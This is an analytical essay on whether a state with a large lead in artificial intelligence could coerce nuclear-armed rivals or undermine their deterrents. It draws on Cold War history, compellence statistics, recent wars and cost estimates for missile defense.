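The strongest reason for leaders to want counterforce weapons is damage limitation, which means reducing, but not eliminating, the harm an enemy's nuclear forces could do. If better American weapons had cut the damage from Soviet retaliation from twenty cities to two, would a president have run greater risks in a crisis?

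As in Tan's formula for a first strike, let V be the value of success and D the damage from failure, which here means nuclear war. Let p be the chance that standing firm leads to that war. A leader who weighs only expected gains and losses will stand firm as long as

p < V / (V + D)

If a leader values the stakes as much as one city and a war would destroy twenty, the leader will accept a risk of war of up to about 5 percent. If a war would destroy only two, the limit rises to 33 percent. But if the leader feels that losing two cities is already 80 percent as bad as losing twenty, the limit rises only to about 6 percent, and the expensive weapons that reduced the losses add almost no bargaining power. The dispute is about whether the horror of nuclear war grows with each city lost or comes mostly with the first few.

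Early in the Cold War, American presidents talked as if the nuclear balance mattered. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg (2002) quotes Eisenhower's private remark that there might be no winners but "we just don't want to lose worse than we have to." Trachtenberg thinks Kennedy, too, might have found a major nuclear attack the least bad choice in a showdown over Berlin, as long as the United States could strike hard enough to avoid massive destruction in return.

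The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is harder to interpret. Waltz claimed that the United States could not attack the Soviet missiles in Cuba, even if an air strike would have destroyed 90 percent of them, because retaliation with the rest would be unacceptable. Trachtenberg replies that Washington accepted the confrontation knowing that it could lead to general war. Without a settlement, he believes, it would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October, by which time it expected some of the missiles to be ready to fire. The settlement came before any such attack, so neither can prove his point. But the crisis counts against the idea that a few surviving weapons make leaders unwilling to take any risk.

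Somewhat uneasily, Castillo accepts Green's evidence that the United States could have greatly limited the damage from a late Cold War nuclear exchange. But he doubts that this advantage would have helped much in bargaining, because even studies of limited attacks projected tens of millions of casualties on each side. He also worries that it would have made crises more dangerous. Striking first is futile when neither side can limit damage, but if it might save many cities, both governments know that it could be tempting.

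In his reply in the roundtable, Green says that a larger American advantage makes a rival both more likely to back down and more afraid of a first strike. If the advantage is too small to make the rival back down, both sides must think the rival's surviving weapons would still restrain Washington. An advantage large enough to make the rival fear a first strike also gives it reason to concede. Green may be too confident about the second case, because a frightened government could also fire early. He admits that nobody can know in advance how much superiority would be enough to matter. Statistical studies of nuclear superiority have had mixed results.

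### Fear of losing control

The skeptics concede that nuclear weapons have made major war between nuclear-armed states unlikely. Avey finds this odd, because they also argue that the theory behind this claim fails to explain arms races, alliances and crises. He thinks the risk of inadvertent escalation explains why major war is unlikely. Inadvertent escalation means nuclear use that senior leaders did not intend, or that they ordered only because they misread what was happening. This is close to the danger Jervis had in mind, but Avey argues that the competition the skeptics describe makes it greater.

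A state that doubts its deterrent will ready its forces in a crisis, for example by dispersing mobile missiles and fitting warheads to them. Those steps make the weapons harder to destroy but easier to fire by mistake or without permission. As leaders learn what their own forces are doing, they tend to become more cautious. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet territory during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy complained that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word".

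Green had already objected to arguments like this one because, if governments are liable to lurch into nuclear war during a crisis, it is unclear why deterrence should be reliable in peacetime. Avey answers that the danger is low when forces are at rest and leaders are busy with other things, and rises as fighting comes closer. That would explain how the superpowers could compete for decades without fighting each other directly.

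Avey's best evidence is an apparent exception, the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, which is the only war between two nuclear-armed states in a widely used dataset. He draws on research that found a low risk of inadvertent escalation there because of where the fighting took place, how India controlled its weapons and how clearly the two sides communicated their limits. India did not widen the war, perhaps partly because Pakistani commanders might have had enough authority to use nuclear weapons on their own. This fits Avey's account, but one war cannot establish it, and he calls his argument preliminary.

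If Avey is right, greater confidence in controlling a war would make war more likely. A government with a large AI lead might believe that its systems could track every enemy unit and predict each response. Avey doubts that digital technology will remove the danger of losing control, since it improves leaders' view of events but also adds new sources of complexity. Leaders' restraint, however, would depend on whether they believed the danger had gone.

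Avey also replies that the pressure to compete varies among nuclear states. British and French nuclear policies are much closer than American policy to what nuclear revolution theorists would expect. The United States has the safest homeland of any nuclear power, yet it has offered the widest nuclear protection to others and worked the hardest to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Perhaps any state that dominated its region would do the same, in which case a stronger China could too. Or the cause may be a specifically American habit of feeling unsafe in an illiberal world.

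Green thinks the United States seeks nuclear superiority because it has promised to defend places close to its rivals' borders, where those rivals care more about the outcome. An AI leader with many such promises would have a strong motive to use its AI to develop counterforce weapons. Britain and France kept their nuclear forces small while allied with the United States. Russia or China would face a leading United States without that protection, so the British and French example is less reassuring for them than it looks.

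### What Cold War advantages bought

Elijah Porter explains in *The Nuclear Revolution* that the United States had an economic and technological advantage in producing high-quality weapons, while the Soviet command economy was better at extracting the resources to build them in large numbers. Wealth and engineering skill thus contributed to the American edge in counterforce and affected how secure the Soviet deterrent was. This undercuts the claim that survival and relative power are separate matters between nuclear powers. They looked separate for long periods because the weaker side spent enormous sums to keep up.

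An AI lead would presumably work the same way, and it might not require any single breakthrough. If ordinary engineers could erode a rival's deterrent by making missiles steadily more accurate, a state with millions of AI engineers might do so faster. The essay *Variable MADness* also notes that Jervis expected MAD to last partly because each superpower could cancel the other's gains. A state could lose that ability if it fell behind a rival whose economy doubled every few years.

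Yet the United States never gained the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, despite two decades of trying and a technological lead. Green himself judges only that it came close to escaping nuclear stalemate. Nor has any other nuclear state disarmed or conquered a nuclear rival. The Cold War therefore shows that a richer, more inventive rival can make a deterrent less secure and more expensive to keep, but not that it can remove the deterrent. It also does not show how much larger the lead would have to be to do so.

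The Soviet Union's last years suggest that a nuclear deterrent can protect a state from invasion without preserving its power. The Soviet Union lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then its own republics, but no foreign army invaded it. Green notes that scholars who otherwise disagree about the end of the Cold War think nuclear weapons were fundamental to the change in Soviet foreign policy. Some argue that the weapons made retreat easier to accept by leaving a margin of safety. A state far behind in AI could hope for similar protection against invasion, but the Soviet example gives it little reason to expect to keep its influence abroad.

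## The case that an AI leader could coerce rivals below the nuclear threshold

A state that leads in AI might try to make a rival decline as the Soviet Union did. It would leave the rival's missiles and submarines alone and take what it wanted in pieces too small for the rival to start a nuclear war over.

If AI never endangers anyone's second strike, the AI leader cannot overrun a nuclear rival or destroy its cities without risking its own cities. It could still use fast conventional attacks, hacking, economic pressure and political interference, and it is not clear that the rival's nuclear weapons would deter any of these.

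### Suicidal threats over small stakes

In *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965), the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that when two states are both sure they could retaliate, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war over a minor quarrel. Both may then feel freer to provoke each other or to fight with conventional weapons. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, because a stable nuclear balance may make lower-level conflict more likely. Snyder acknowledged that the opposite might also happen, since the fear that a small war could turn nuclear could discourage states from starting one.

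A year later, in *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a state could exploit this gap through salami tactics, taking one thin slice at a time. His example was a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Soon he is wading, and his parents have never seen a moment that clearly calls for punishment.

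The formula for standing firm in a crisis, V / (V + D), helps explain why this can work. V is what the laggard would lose by giving way, and D is again the damage from nuclear war. Suppose a war would destroy twenty of the laggard's cities, and the AI leader takes something worth a fifth of a city. The laggard should accept only about a 1 percent risk of war to keep it. If the leader demanded twenty such things at once, worth four cities together, the acceptable risk would rise to about 17 percent.

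Salami tactics are still risky for the leader. It can stop at any point, but if each step has a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, twenty steps have a combined chance of about 18 percent. A laggard that sees the first small loss as the start of a series will also run a larger risk to prevent it, which is one of the reasons Jervis expects defenders to resist even limited demands. Salami tactics therefore work best against a victim that recognizes the series late or cannot say at what point it would resist.

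### Thresholds that governments leave vague

Nuclear states seldom say how much coercion they would tolerate before using nuclear weapons. Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved nuclear use against a conventional attack for cases where the existence of the state was in jeopardy. In November 2024, Russia loosened this to allow nuclear use against conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or to those of Belarus. The doctrine now also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information of a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that are crossing its border. Russia has not defined "critical" or "massive", and the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

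Other governments are no more precise about when they would use nuclear weapons. The United States said in its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* that it would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances, which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on its people, infrastructure or nuclear warning and command systems. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Taken literally, that promise rules out a nuclear response to drone attacks, hacking or an embargo, though many foreign analysts doubt that Beijing would keep it in an extreme case.

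Pakistan has come closest to listing the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Khalid Kidwai, then the head of its nuclear planning staff, described them to two visiting Italian physicists, who published his remarks in 2002. He said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy, or pushed it into political destabilization. These conditions cover most of what an AI leader could attempt. But Kidwai didn't say how much lost territory or economic damage he meant, and a careful opponent could start well below any plausible threshold.

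Governments are deliberately vague about their threshold for nuclear use, because a rival that doesn't know where it is has to stay some distance below it. But the rival can probe. Each time it takes something without provoking a nuclear response, it learns that the threshold is higher than the doctrine implied.

### Seizing ground with autonomous weapons

An AI leader might field very large numbers of drones and ground robots that find their own targets and coordinate with little human direction. It could use them to take an island, a strip of border or an offshore gas field within hours, before the laggard's government understood what was happening. The laggard would then have to accept the loss or start a bigger war to reverse it. The leader would lose few soldiers, so such an operation would be easier to order.

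The laggard might accept the loss. Lombard, in *Second-Strike Nuclear Forces and Neorealist Theory*, an honours thesis on how nuclear weapons change the balance of power, points out that defeat in a limited war does not cost a state its sovereignty, and he presumes the losing side would choose it over annihilation. Yet, like Jervis, he thinks the risk of escalation largely deters limited war between nuclear states. The communications the two governments would need to negotiate an end to the war are fragile and might not last long even in a conventional war. An AI leader that jammed and hacked widely would make this problem worse.

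The laggard could plausibly use nuclear weapons if attackers approached its capital, destroyed most of its army or came near its nuclear bases. Drones sent to destroy air-defense radars might unintentionally pass close to a garrison of mobile missiles, and the officers there could mistake them for the start of a disarming attack. The leader's safest targets are therefore small, remote and of little military importance, which limits how much it could win this way.

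### Cyber disruption

As AI systems get better at finding flaws in software, the leader could become able to shut down a rival's banks, power stations, ports or telephone networks, perhaps for an afternoon as a warning or for weeks as a punishment. The leader could deny responsibility, and the attack might kill few people directly, so a nuclear reply would look far out of proportion.

An early case is the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia, which came after its government removed a Soviet war memorial from central Tallinn. Lombard, who attributes the attack to Russia, reports that it affected more than a million computers and temporarily paralyzed telecommunications and government, bank and media websites. NATO, which Estonia had already joined, did not respond with force, but Estonia did not put the memorial back.

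That failure illustrates a general problem with using cyber threats to bargain. To be believed, the attacker has to give some idea of what it can do, but a specific enough warning helps the target find and repair the flaw. A leader with far better AI might have so many ways into a target's systems that it could reveal a few and still carry out its threat, which would greatly reduce the problem.

A cyber campaign could come near the nuclear threshold if it cut off power and water long enough to kill people on the scale of a bombing, or if intruders reached the networks that warn of attack or carry launch orders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy warned that anything resembling an attack on nuclear command systems could set off a spiral of escalation. The victim may be unable to tell whether the intruders are spying, preparing to extort a trade concession or preparing to block retaliation.

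### Economic exclusion and outgrowth

Lombard makes the general argument that nuclear weapons fully compensate for a state's military weakness but that nothing comparable compensates for economic weakness, so nuclear states still have to worry about a rival's wealth. He thinks an embargo that suddenly threatened a nuclear state's vital interests would be much like a nuclear first strike and would invite nuclear retaliation. Trade barriers, financial pressure and denial of technology are safer for the state imposing them because they work gradually. He concludes that nuclear states can endanger one another's survival only over the medium and long term.

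Lombard's main evidence is the Soviet collapse. Western governments kept the Soviet Union out of the international economic system, which aggravated its low productivity. In 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said his country was "surrounded not by invincible armies but by superior economies". Lombard acknowledges that scholars still disagree about the causes of the collapse, and that some give most of the credit to Gorbachev himself. Economic weakness probably made the collapse possible but not inevitable, since a different leader might have held on to a poorer country for decades, as North Korea's rulers have.

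An AI leader might not even need to exclude anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from a research group that studies advanced AI, explores whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by growing. That term means a lead large enough for one state to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep doing so. When two countries grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output, and its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. Forethought represents this with the equation

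Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The table applies it to a leader that starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 5 percent in the beginning, and to everyone else combined. These starting values are illustrative.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
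| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

The rest of the world also grows faster every year but still falls further behind. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it could only describe a phase of growth before physical limits took effect.

This works only for a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output, since otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent, with the ratio of American output to everyone else's going from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

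Forethought takes most seriously the objection that lagging countries would copy the leader. Rivals can train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's AI, steal designs and take apart exported robots. The leader's companies would also want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, which would put much of the new machinery in other countries. Forethought therefore thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A coalition that extended today's export controls on AI chips would be the most likely to make that effort.

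There are also doubts about how fast AI will advance and spread. Economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress. The Modern War Institute at West Point, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, notes that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through economies, and that a state's ability to absorb a technology often matters more than inventing it.

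Even so, other governments have reason to worry about American intentions. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing nations pulled ahead of the rest. It describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". Officials in Beijing or Moscow could reasonably infer that the United States aims to outgrow other countries.

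It is hard to say when one country outgrowing the rest of the world would provoke nuclear use, because growth at home is not an attack and no single year of it demands a response. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. One participant in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation with enough of a head start could do so if others did not attack or blockade it. A laggard could threaten nuclear war unless the leader stopped building data centers. But this would be compellence, an attempt to force a rival to change course, and the leader would have to give up something of enormous value. The laggard's nuclear weapons are much better suited to protecting what it already has than to stopping a rival's growth.

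Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and Forethought suggests that a leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by taking control of unclaimed energy and materials in space. The laggard could never catch up, even though nobody had attacked it or taken its territory.

### Political subversion

An AI leader could also try to influence the people who control the deterrent. It could tailor propaganda to individual voters, fabricate recordings of politicians, advise and finance opposition movements, and blackmail officials whose messages its systems had read. It might want only to defeat a bill on foreign investment, or to bring in a friendlier government. A new government would inherit every warhead but might not want to threaten the state that had helped it into office. Subversion could therefore win concessions on vital matters that could not be safely won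 by drone attacks or embargoes.

There is little evidence that coercion below the nuclear threshold would work. When 80,000 Hours asked whether a state with superintelligent AI could coerce nuclear rivals without touching their arsenals, Winter-Levy said that new kinds of competition might well bypass nuclear weapons. But he called the record of economic sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations against nuclear-armed opponents "extremely mixed", and said this was putting it generously. Much better AI could improve that record, but it could also help the target detect fakes and censor its own networks. Russia and China already restrict what their citizens can read.

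A government that believed it was about to fall to a foreign plot might make nuclear threats, but carrying them out would do little to save it from its own citizens. The more realistic danger is that it would lose control of the weapons during an upheaval. The Modern War Institute imagines AI-made deepfakes that impersonate people in a nuclear chain of command. If officers could no longer trust their orders, a campaign meant to stay political would become a nuclear crisis.

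### How often threats have worked

The best-known statistical study of coercion by nuclear states is *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. In *Standoffs*, the chapter on crises, they analyze 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded something and threatened force if the target refused. They exclude demands made by states already at war. A threat counts as a success only if the target complies without large-scale fighting. The 1991 Gulf War is therefore a failure, because Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to drive it out.

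*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, reports that nuclear states' coercive threats succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other states. Facing a target without nuclear weapons gave nuclear states no statistical advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined the 19 cases of explicit nuclear threats and found that 10 succeeded, according to the Center for Security Policy Studies (2017).

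Matthew Kroenig reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He argues that a state with nuclear superiority would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run greater risks in a crisis and gets its way more often. The dispute is partly about data. The book builds on Kroenig's 2013 article, which uses a large database of international crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the entries contain no coercive threat. For example, the database lists the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States made no demands of the Soviet Union.

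Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* describes a reanalysis that avoids this objection by using Sechser and Fuhrmann's own data. It finds that the nuclear balance is fundamental to which threats succeed. An average over all nuclear states could conceal this if states with an advantage did well and the others did badly. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) takes a position in between, finding that nuclear compellence succeeds 30 percent of the time and is more likely to work when one side could do far more nuclear damage than the other.

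| Source | Threats counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association | All compellent threats by nuclear states | 20% |
| Arms Control Association | Those by non-nuclear states | 32% |
| Good Authority | Those by non-nuclear states since 1945 | 23% (16 of 69) |
| Center for Security Policy Studies | Explicit nuclear threats | 53% (10 of 19) |
| Downes and Glaser | Nuclear compellence | 30% |

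Much of the gap between 20 and 32 percent must come from threats made before nuclear weapons existed, because non-nuclear states succeeded 23 percent of the time after 1945. Nuclear states made only about 50 threats, and one or two more successes would have erased the remaining difference. The data are consistent with nuclear weapons giving no advantage in compellence, but they are too sparse to rule out a modest one.

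In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats tend to work if the challenger could seize the disputed item by force and if carrying out the threat would do it little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, since they destroy what the challenger wants and using them would turn other states against it. Autonomous weapons might meet the first condition, and cyberattacks might meet the second. Their theory therefore gives some support to the idea that AI could help a state coerce rivals more effectively than its nuclear weapons have.

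Success rates could also miss much of what an AI leader gained. Kyle Beardsley points out in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) that states in a better bargaining position are likely to ask for more. A leader that doubled its demands and still succeeded a fifth of the time would win twice as much. The data would also omit what a state gained by grabbing an island or outgrowing its rival, because neither involves a threat that the rival could refuse.

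However, Sechser observes that powerful states have a surprisingly poor record of coercing others. He lists American efforts to make Iran renegotiate its nuclear deal, North Korea disarm and China change its trade policy, none of which had succeeded when he wrote. One plausible reason is that giving in to a much stronger state invites more demands. If so, a larger AI lead might make rivals less willing to give in.

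### North Korea, Russia, India and Pakistan

North Korea is the clearest failure of economic pressure. The United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions after the nuclear test of 2006, and in 2016 and 2017 it banned most of the country's main exports. North Korea kept its weapons and built more. Its arsenal can't fully explain why the sanctions failed, because its government was willing to let its people go hungry and China continued to trade with it. Sanctions did help to keep the country poor and technologically backward, and an AI leader might be content to hold a rival back in this way even if it couldn't compel the rival to change its policies.

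The war in Ukraine tests several parts of this argument. The United States and its allies used something very close to salami tactics, arming Russia's opponent in stages and later adding tanks, aircraft and longer-range missiles. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay on recent wars involving nuclear powers, argues that they increased their aid in a measured way that avoided an escalatory response. Russia also kept its attacks off NATO territory. But the approach was risky. According to the same essay, President Vladimir Putin evidently came close to using tactical nuclear weapons in 2022, when his troops faced a rout in southeastern Ukraine. Advice from his commanders and public pressure from China and India seem to have helped stop him.

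In June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear deterrent. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts how Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near air bases across Russia and launched them using the Russian mobile phone network. By Ukraine's count, the drones hit 41 aircraft, including some used for nuclear command and control, and destroyed at least ten strategic bombers. Russia had warned in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it replied with 400 drones and 40 missiles, all conventional.

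The strike suggests that Russia's real threshold for nuclear use was well above its stated one, at least for this attack by this opponent. Russia could still retaliate with its submarines and land-based missiles, and Ukraine was a smaller, non-nuclear country defending itself. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers, Moscow might have taken the strike for the start of a disarming attack. Ukraine did real damage but did not make Russia end the war.

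India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir and India blamed Pakistan. Each struck far across the other's border, in what *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* calls their most serious conventional conflict since 1999. India, whose economy is roughly ten times the size of Pakistan's, could hit Pakistani territory despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons, as Snyder's paradox would suggest. But it did not try to conquer any, and fear of escalation brought in outside mediators who helped end the fighting quickly. India had also suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus, and Pakistan announced that it would treat any diversion of its share as an act of war, which suggests that Kidwai's economic threshold still matters.

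In these cases, nuclear weapons did not stop opponents from doing considerable harm to the states that owned them, but that harm did not make any of those states give up something it regarded as vital. None of the opponents had a technological lead close to the one advanced AI might bring, so the cases are better evidence of where nuclear thresholds lie than of how much pressure a nuclear state can withstand.

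### States that rely on someone else's deterrent

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they could not retaliate against an AI leader with nuclear weapons of their own. Iran is a recent example of how exposed such a state can be. Since February 2026 the United States and Israel have killed Iranian leaders and leveled military infrastructure there. Weak states can still resist. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, counts it as an important success that Ukraine remains unconquered and nuclear weapons unused, although the invasion was a failure of deterrence. But Ukraine has depended on rich allies, and a state facing the AI leader might find none willing to help.

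Extended deterrence, a nuclear power's promise to defend its allies, makes those allies somewhat safer. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* credits the American promise with having so far prevented conventional war in Europe and East Asia. Salami tactics are especially dangerous to such a promise, because a government that would hardly risk nuclear war over its own islet is even less likely to risk it over an ally's islet or power grid. If the protector is also the state falling behind in AI, it will have weaker conventional forces with which to help, and it will have to rely more on its nuclear threat just as that threat becomes less credible.

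An ally of the AI leader has to worry about its own protector, against which it has no deterrent. Forethought describes how a group with 51 percent of world output could outgrow everyone else, after which a little over half of that group could do the same to the rest. Shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this, but a small ally would have little say. The Polish president and several German politicians have suggested that their countries should get nuclear weapons, and support for the idea is growing in South Korea. Larger differences in AI power would probably increase that interest.

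### What a deterrent prevents and what it permits

A secure deterrent protects a state well against losses that are large, sudden and clearly caused by another state, such as conquest, the destruction of its army or a blockade that starves its cities. An AI leader that attempted any of these would risk its own survival. The deterrent gives much less protection to allies, foreign markets, disputed islands and access to advanced technology, and almost none against a rival that simply grows faster. Subversion is the least certain case, because it could bring down a government but there may never be a moment when using nuclear weapons would help.

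The claim that an AI leader could coerce nuclear rivals is therefore plausible for secondary interests and weak for vital ones, though many small losses might add up to a vital one. A state that spent twenty years losing export earnings, advanced chips and its best engineers would find it harder to build quiet submarines or replace aging missiles. No single loss would have given it a good reason to use its nuclear weapons, and by the end it might no longer be able to count on them.

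## The case that a large AI lead would defeat the deterrent itself

Wearing down a rival's deterrent through lost export earnings and departing engineers could take decades. Some writers on AI expect that a state with a large enough AI lead would defeat the deterrent much faster, perhaps within a few years of pulling ahead, by finding the rival's nuclear weapons, destroying most of them and intercepting the rest. The rival would then have no protection left against conquest, and the leader would no longer need to keep its demands small.

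### From the Gulf War to a strategic monopoly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of this claim in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a state with superintelligence (AI much smarter than the smartest people) could use billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

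Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks in that war, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought a lead of months might suffice if AI improved fast enough. He expected such a lead to be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors would locate submarines and mobile missiles, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

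The Gulf War shows how better technology can defeat an army in the field, but it is a poor guide to disarming a nuclear state. The coalition could win without destroying every Iraqi tank, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. If the other 1 percent, about three weapons, had carried nuclear warheads, they could have destroyed three Israeli cities.

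Goldstein and Salib, writing partly in answer to Aschenbrenner, point out that nuclear arsenals are primitive by modern standards. The first bombs contained no computing equipment, and missiles can still run on technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognize. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. This is a good reply to the idea that a country with a large AI lead could disable the weapons remotely. It is less persuasive if that country could find the weapons and fire missiles at them, because old technology doesn't make a missile truck any harder to destroy.

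In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. It might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, or from a missile defense that stopped any retaliation. They present these as possibilities without estimating their likelihood, and they think rivals would sabotage the leader's AI projects before it got that far.

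Their most important point is that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation. A state that fell behind could not protect itself by countering one new weapon, because others would follow. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine", an AI that sows confusion through elaborate deceptions, as something that might undermine deterrence. But Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes how RAND researcher Edward Geist uses the same phrase to argue that deterrence may hold, because if AI improves military deception, an attacker will be less sure that it has found every weapon.

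### Disarming a rival as a question of cost

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes an argument that depends much less on unknown inventions. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do at once: keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that none of this is physically impossible, but that it has always cost too much to do on the necessary scale.

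Even the nuclear taboo depends partly on technology. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so they carried large warheads whose fallout would have killed millions. Pimpale expects future missiles to land within meters of their targets, so they could carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people, a number that governments have accepted in other wars.

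The slow arrival of new weapons has also protected deterrents. Long-range missiles, multiple warheads and accurate guidance arrived over several decades, so the other side had time to respond to each. The United States would have been much more tempted to strike first if it had acquired all of them in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers parked at airfields. Automated research could create a similar situation by making the necessary weapons affordable and delivering many advances at once, before the rival had adapted to any of them. This case is stronger than Aschenbrenner's because it only requires developing things that engineers already know how to build, but more cheaply and quickly.

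Pimpale compares the cost of an interceptor with the cost of the missile it stops, a measure called the cost-exchange ratio. If the interceptor costs $10 million and the missile costs $1 million, the ratio is 10 to 1, and the attacker can overcome the defense by building more missiles. He then supposes that AI cuts the price of the leader's interceptors to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The leader would then spend ten cents to counter each dollar the rival spent on missiles, and the rival could no longer save its deterrent by building more.

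### What a tenfold saving would buy

Pimpale's example requires a hundredfold cut in the cost of an interceptor, which is much larger than the cut he forecasts. He thinks AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. That would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Even if an interceptor cost the same as a missile, the leader would be at a disadvantage if its interceptors sometimes missed. If each one hits half the time, and the misses are independent, the leader needs five interceptors to have a 97 percent chance of stopping one missile, so it must spend five times as much as the laggard.

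A rich leader might be able to afford that. Let r be the cost-exchange ratio and g the size of the leader's economy relative to the laggard's. For every 1 percent of its output that the laggard spends on new missiles, the leader must spend r/g percent of its own. In the opening example, the leader's economy was about four and a half times the laggard's after twenty years. The share of output the leader must spend would then be less than a quarter of the laggard's share at a ratio of 1, and slightly more than the laggard's at a ratio of 5. Cheaper weapons and faster growth are therefore more dangerous together than separately, and the outcome can depend on how often an interceptor hits.

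The tenfold cut is also open to doubt. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and overheads such as finance, contracts and legal work take another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is spent on building and launching the rockets. Even if AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. The table shows how far production costs would also have to fall to achieve a tenfold cut.

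| Target for total cost | Fall needed if production is 31% of spending | Fall needed if production is 51% |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of today's | 35% | 61% |
| One-tenth | 68% | 80% |
| One-hundredth | 97% | 98% |

Pimpale answers that production includes a good deal of office work, such as quality control and test engineering, and that many of the parts are expensive for the same reasons as the rockets. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may be worth a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over a small number of units. He also expects larger savings on military products, because they require more paperwork and human engineers need security clearances, which raises their wages.

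A 70 or 80 percent fall in production costs is conceivable. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale compares the cost of reaching low orbit on two medium-sized rockets. Antares costs about $12,900 per kilogram, while SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs about $2,900, or 78 percent less. But SpaceX achieved its lower cost largely by reusing its rockets and flying them often, before AI could do much engineering.

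The two launch companies are an imperfect model because they spend heavily on research and build few rockets, so research makes up a large part of each rocket's price. A leader that wanted to block retaliation would need tens of thousands of interceptors. At that volume, research is already a small part of the price of each interceptor, so automating it would save little more. Mass production might make interceptors much cheaper, but Pimpale cannot count the same saving once for volume and again for AI.

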